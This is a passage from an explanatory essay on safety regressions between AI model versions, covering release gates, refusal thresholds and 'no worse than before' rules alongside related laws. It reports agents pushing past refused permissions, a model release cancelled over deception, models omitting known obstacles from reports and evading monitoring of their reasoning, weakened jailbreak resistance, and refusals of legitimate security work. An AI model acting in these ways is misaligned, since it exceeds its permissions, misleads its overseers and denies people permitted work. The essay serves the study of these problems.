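Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within scope and avoiding laziness when it meets friction. A good agent tries another way when it meets ordinary friction, such as a program that crashes, but stops when it meets a limit, such as a refused permission. Training that rewards finished tasks can strengthen a general tendency to keep going, which helps with friction but does harm when the obstacle is a limit.

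An invented set of 100 obstacles, 80 of them friction and 20 of them limits, shows how this can look in a test.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up at ordinary friction (of 80) | 32 | 8 |
| Pushes past a real limit (of 20) | 2 | 6 |
| Total mistakes | 34 | 14 |

The total number of failures falls by more than half, so a single score for handling obstacles would show a large improvement even though unauthorized actions have tripled. Rewarding the agent for stopping more often would make it give up too easily again. To improve on both counts, the model has to learn to distinguish obstacles it should work around from limits it should respect, so the training tasks must include both.

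OpenAI chose to retrain. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that the company planned to keep the base model, look for the root cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behavior. Keeping the base model suggests that OpenAI expected to fix the problem in later training.

OpenAI continued with other models in the family despite the decision. In October, it published a system card for a sister model, GPT-6.1 Terra, titled *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The addendum covers several of the alignment tests from Astra's card, including Respecting Warnings and a group of tests on deceiving users.

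### GPT-6.2: a stricter boundary

Seven weeks after the cancellation, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol. In early tests, both had resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI responded by adjusting the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests, which Mowshowitz describes as a partial fix. Mowshowitz's summary of the card's main findings gives no refusal rates from before or after the adjustment. The nearest baseline is OpenAI's report that the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

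Changing the cutoff at which a model refuses requests can restore its refusal rate without restoring its ability to recognize harmful requests. Suppose a model rates the danger of each request and refuses everything rated above 1.63. Ratings for harmless and harmful requests are normally distributed around averages of 0 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The model then refuses 91.5% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. If an update makes disguised requests harder to recognize and lowers the average rating of harmful requests to 2.5, the model refuses only 81% of them. Lowering the cutoff to 1.13 brings the rate back to 91.5%, but the model now refuses 13% of harmless requests.

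OpenAI acknowledged a drawback of this kind. It tightened the default restrictions on riskier cybersecurity requests, which limits some legitimate research into software flaws, and said both models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

Restoring the old refusal rate might not have been enough, because the new models can do more damage when a refusal fails. In an OpenAI test based on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. As a rough illustration, suppose these rates also applied to requests that get past the model's refusals. GPT-6 Astra, which failed to refuse 8.5% of jailbreak attempts, would then have produced a working exploit in 2.7% of them overall (8.5% × 31.5%). To keep that figure from rising, GPT-6.2 Astra would have to refuse about 95% of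 jailbreak attempts.

Some regressions remained at release. Both models more often left out known obstacles when they reported on their work, and OpenAI said it was still investigating why. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning.

The omissions resemble one of the two faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. They may have been milder in GPT-6.2, or OpenAI may have accepted them because the new models otherwise did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Without scores for GPT-6.1 Astra on the same tests, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. But the release shows that OpenAI doesn't require a new model to match its predecessor on every safety measure.

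### Release gates

A model has to pass a blocking test before it can go further, while a tracked test only informs people's judgment. Until the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI's tests for hallucination and deception were mostly tracked tests.

By November 2026, OpenAI required safety checks at several points in a model's development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides development into research in isolated environments, internal use by employees, and release to the public, and a model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. Since GPT-6 Astra, the company has also required a blocking alignment evaluation before internal use. *How we measure alignment* explains that during reinforcement learning, OpenAI instead tracks how often monitors flag misbehavior and uses the trend to help decide whether to continue, change or pause the run.

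The same regression can matter more as a model gains wider access. During research, when OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It relies more on alignment once the model has wider access, so an agent that ignores limits may be acceptable in a sealed environment but not when it is working with a customer's files.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees the process. The November account is looser about the stage reviews, whose conclusions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. This arrangement lets people weigh evidence that scores miss, such as a tester's unease. It also leaves the decision with executives who answer for the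 cost of a delay, so a pass mark written down before the tests would usefully constrain them.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the GPT-6.1 decision, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a non-inferiority test does. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration that it is working towards.

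None of this requires a new model to be at least as safe as the one before. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High threshold for a dangerous capability can't be released to users until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. A new version that refuses less often than its predecessor can still pass if the remaining safeguards are sufficient.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organization that evaluates AI models, lists features that such policies share, including a commitment to halt development if a worrying capability emerges before the developer has safeguards for it. The list does not include comparing a model with its previous version. The companies revise their policies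 often, but their releases are consistent with this omission. Google released Gemini 2.5 Flash although it did worse than its predecessor on automated safety tests, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 although it scored slightly worse than Opus 5 in its alignment audit.

### "No worse than before" or good enough?

A fixed limit and a rule against getting worse can each pass a version that most people would want to stop. Suppose a developer will accept a compliance rate of at most 2% for harmful requests in some category. A new version at 1.5% passes, even if the rate has tripled from its predecessor's 0.5%. A rule that only forbids getting worse would fail that version, but it would pass one at 2.5% if its predecessor was at 3%.

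The case for a relative rule is that the old version shows what is achievable. If a developer's last model refused 99.5% of certain requests, users can reasonably ask why the next one should refuse fewer. With a relative rule, developers also don't have to settle how much risk is acceptable in general, and a test's arbitrary difficulty matters less because both versions take the same test. Railway engineers have long used such a rule, the French principle GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the comparable system it replaces.

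One objection is that a relative rule penalizes careful developers. A company whose last model was excellent faces a harder test than a competitor whose last model was poor, and it could make its next release easier to pass by being less strict now. The rule can also preserve flaws, for example by blocking an update that stops refusing harmless questions but makes a few crude jokes. And if the rule applies separately to dozens of categories, almost every update will look worse in at least one, if only by chance. The word "overall" in GAMAB addresses the last problem, but only by letting a gain in one area offset a loss in another.

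Another weakness of comparing a model with its predecessor is that the same behavior becomes more dangerous as abilities grow, as in the exploit calculation for GPT-6.2. The earlier model may also lack an ability that the new one has, which leaves no baseline for comparison.

An absolute standard can take account of all this because it is based on the harm. It can apply equally to every company and allows sensible tradeoffs above the minimum. The main difficulty is choosing the level. Few people could justify choosing 2% over 1% or 3%, and a test that is too easy makes any level meaningless. Competition can also push the level down. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided, among other conditions, that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall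 risk of severe harm.

An absolute standard also gives no warning until a model fails it. OpenAI proposed in November 2026 that developers be required to show sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds, and that the criteria for the first threshold focus on whether people can still monitor the models. GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was even harder. A relative rule would have flagged both declines. Under an absolute rule, each release could pass until one was so close to the limit that any further decline would fail.

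It makes sense to use both rules, with different consequences. A model that misses the absolute standard should not be released. If a model scores worse than its predecessor or the anchor by more than a set margin, its release should wait until the developer has found the cause or has explained in writing, alongside the scores, why the loss is worth accepting. For the gravest harms, no gain elsewhere should excuse a loss.

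### Weights that anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot use several of these responses. It can take down the download page, but it cannot delete the copies that people already have. Other companies may also be serving the model, and their customers get a corrected version only if each company installs it. Whoever runs the model can also remove a filter or a stricter system prompt.

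Developers of open-weight models can dependably act on a regression only before they publish the weights, and the relevant test is of the model alone, without added safeguards. It is less clear how much a lost refusal matters, because anyone with the weights can often remove most refusals with a little fine-tuning. Intact refusals would therefore delay an attacker only slightly. Losing them mainly affects ordinary users and small companies that run the model unmodified.

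Closed models have a milder form of the problem. Restoring the old default doesn't help customers who have pinned their software to a faulty snapshot, so the developer has to retire the snapshot or persuade them to switch.

### What the law requires after an update

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law does not require particular tests or a comparison with the previous version. It also does not define "substantially modified", but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a change is substantial.

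They must also follow those frameworks, so a company's promise to repeat certain tests after every update becomes a legal duty. The wording therefore matters more than it once did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, partly because new laws increasingly use such frameworks to hold companies accountable.

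New York amended its RAISE Act after passage, bringing it close to California's law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It appears to include the same duty to report on new and substantially modified models, again with the developer judging what is substantial, but companies should check the final text before relying on that.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, goes further. Signatories give regulators a report on each model that poses systemic risk, and must update it when they have reason to think that their case for the model's safety no longer holds. A material change in the model's capabilities can trigger an update, and if the change is deliberate, the new assessment must come before the release. The code uses these triggers instead of a definition of substantial modification. The AI Act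 defines that term for AI systems that need a conformity assessment, as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or the system's intended purpose.

OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices match the Californian and European rules. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework requires updates when a model's capabilities change materially or when new integrations raise the risk.

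All these duties concern very large harms. SB 53, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A drop in jailbreak resistance on cyberattacks could meet that definition. A chatbot that starts to flatter its users, or that gives fewer teenagers a crisis line number, almost certainly doesn't. Its developer can therefore usually decide alone whether to test for these regressions and whether to disclose them.
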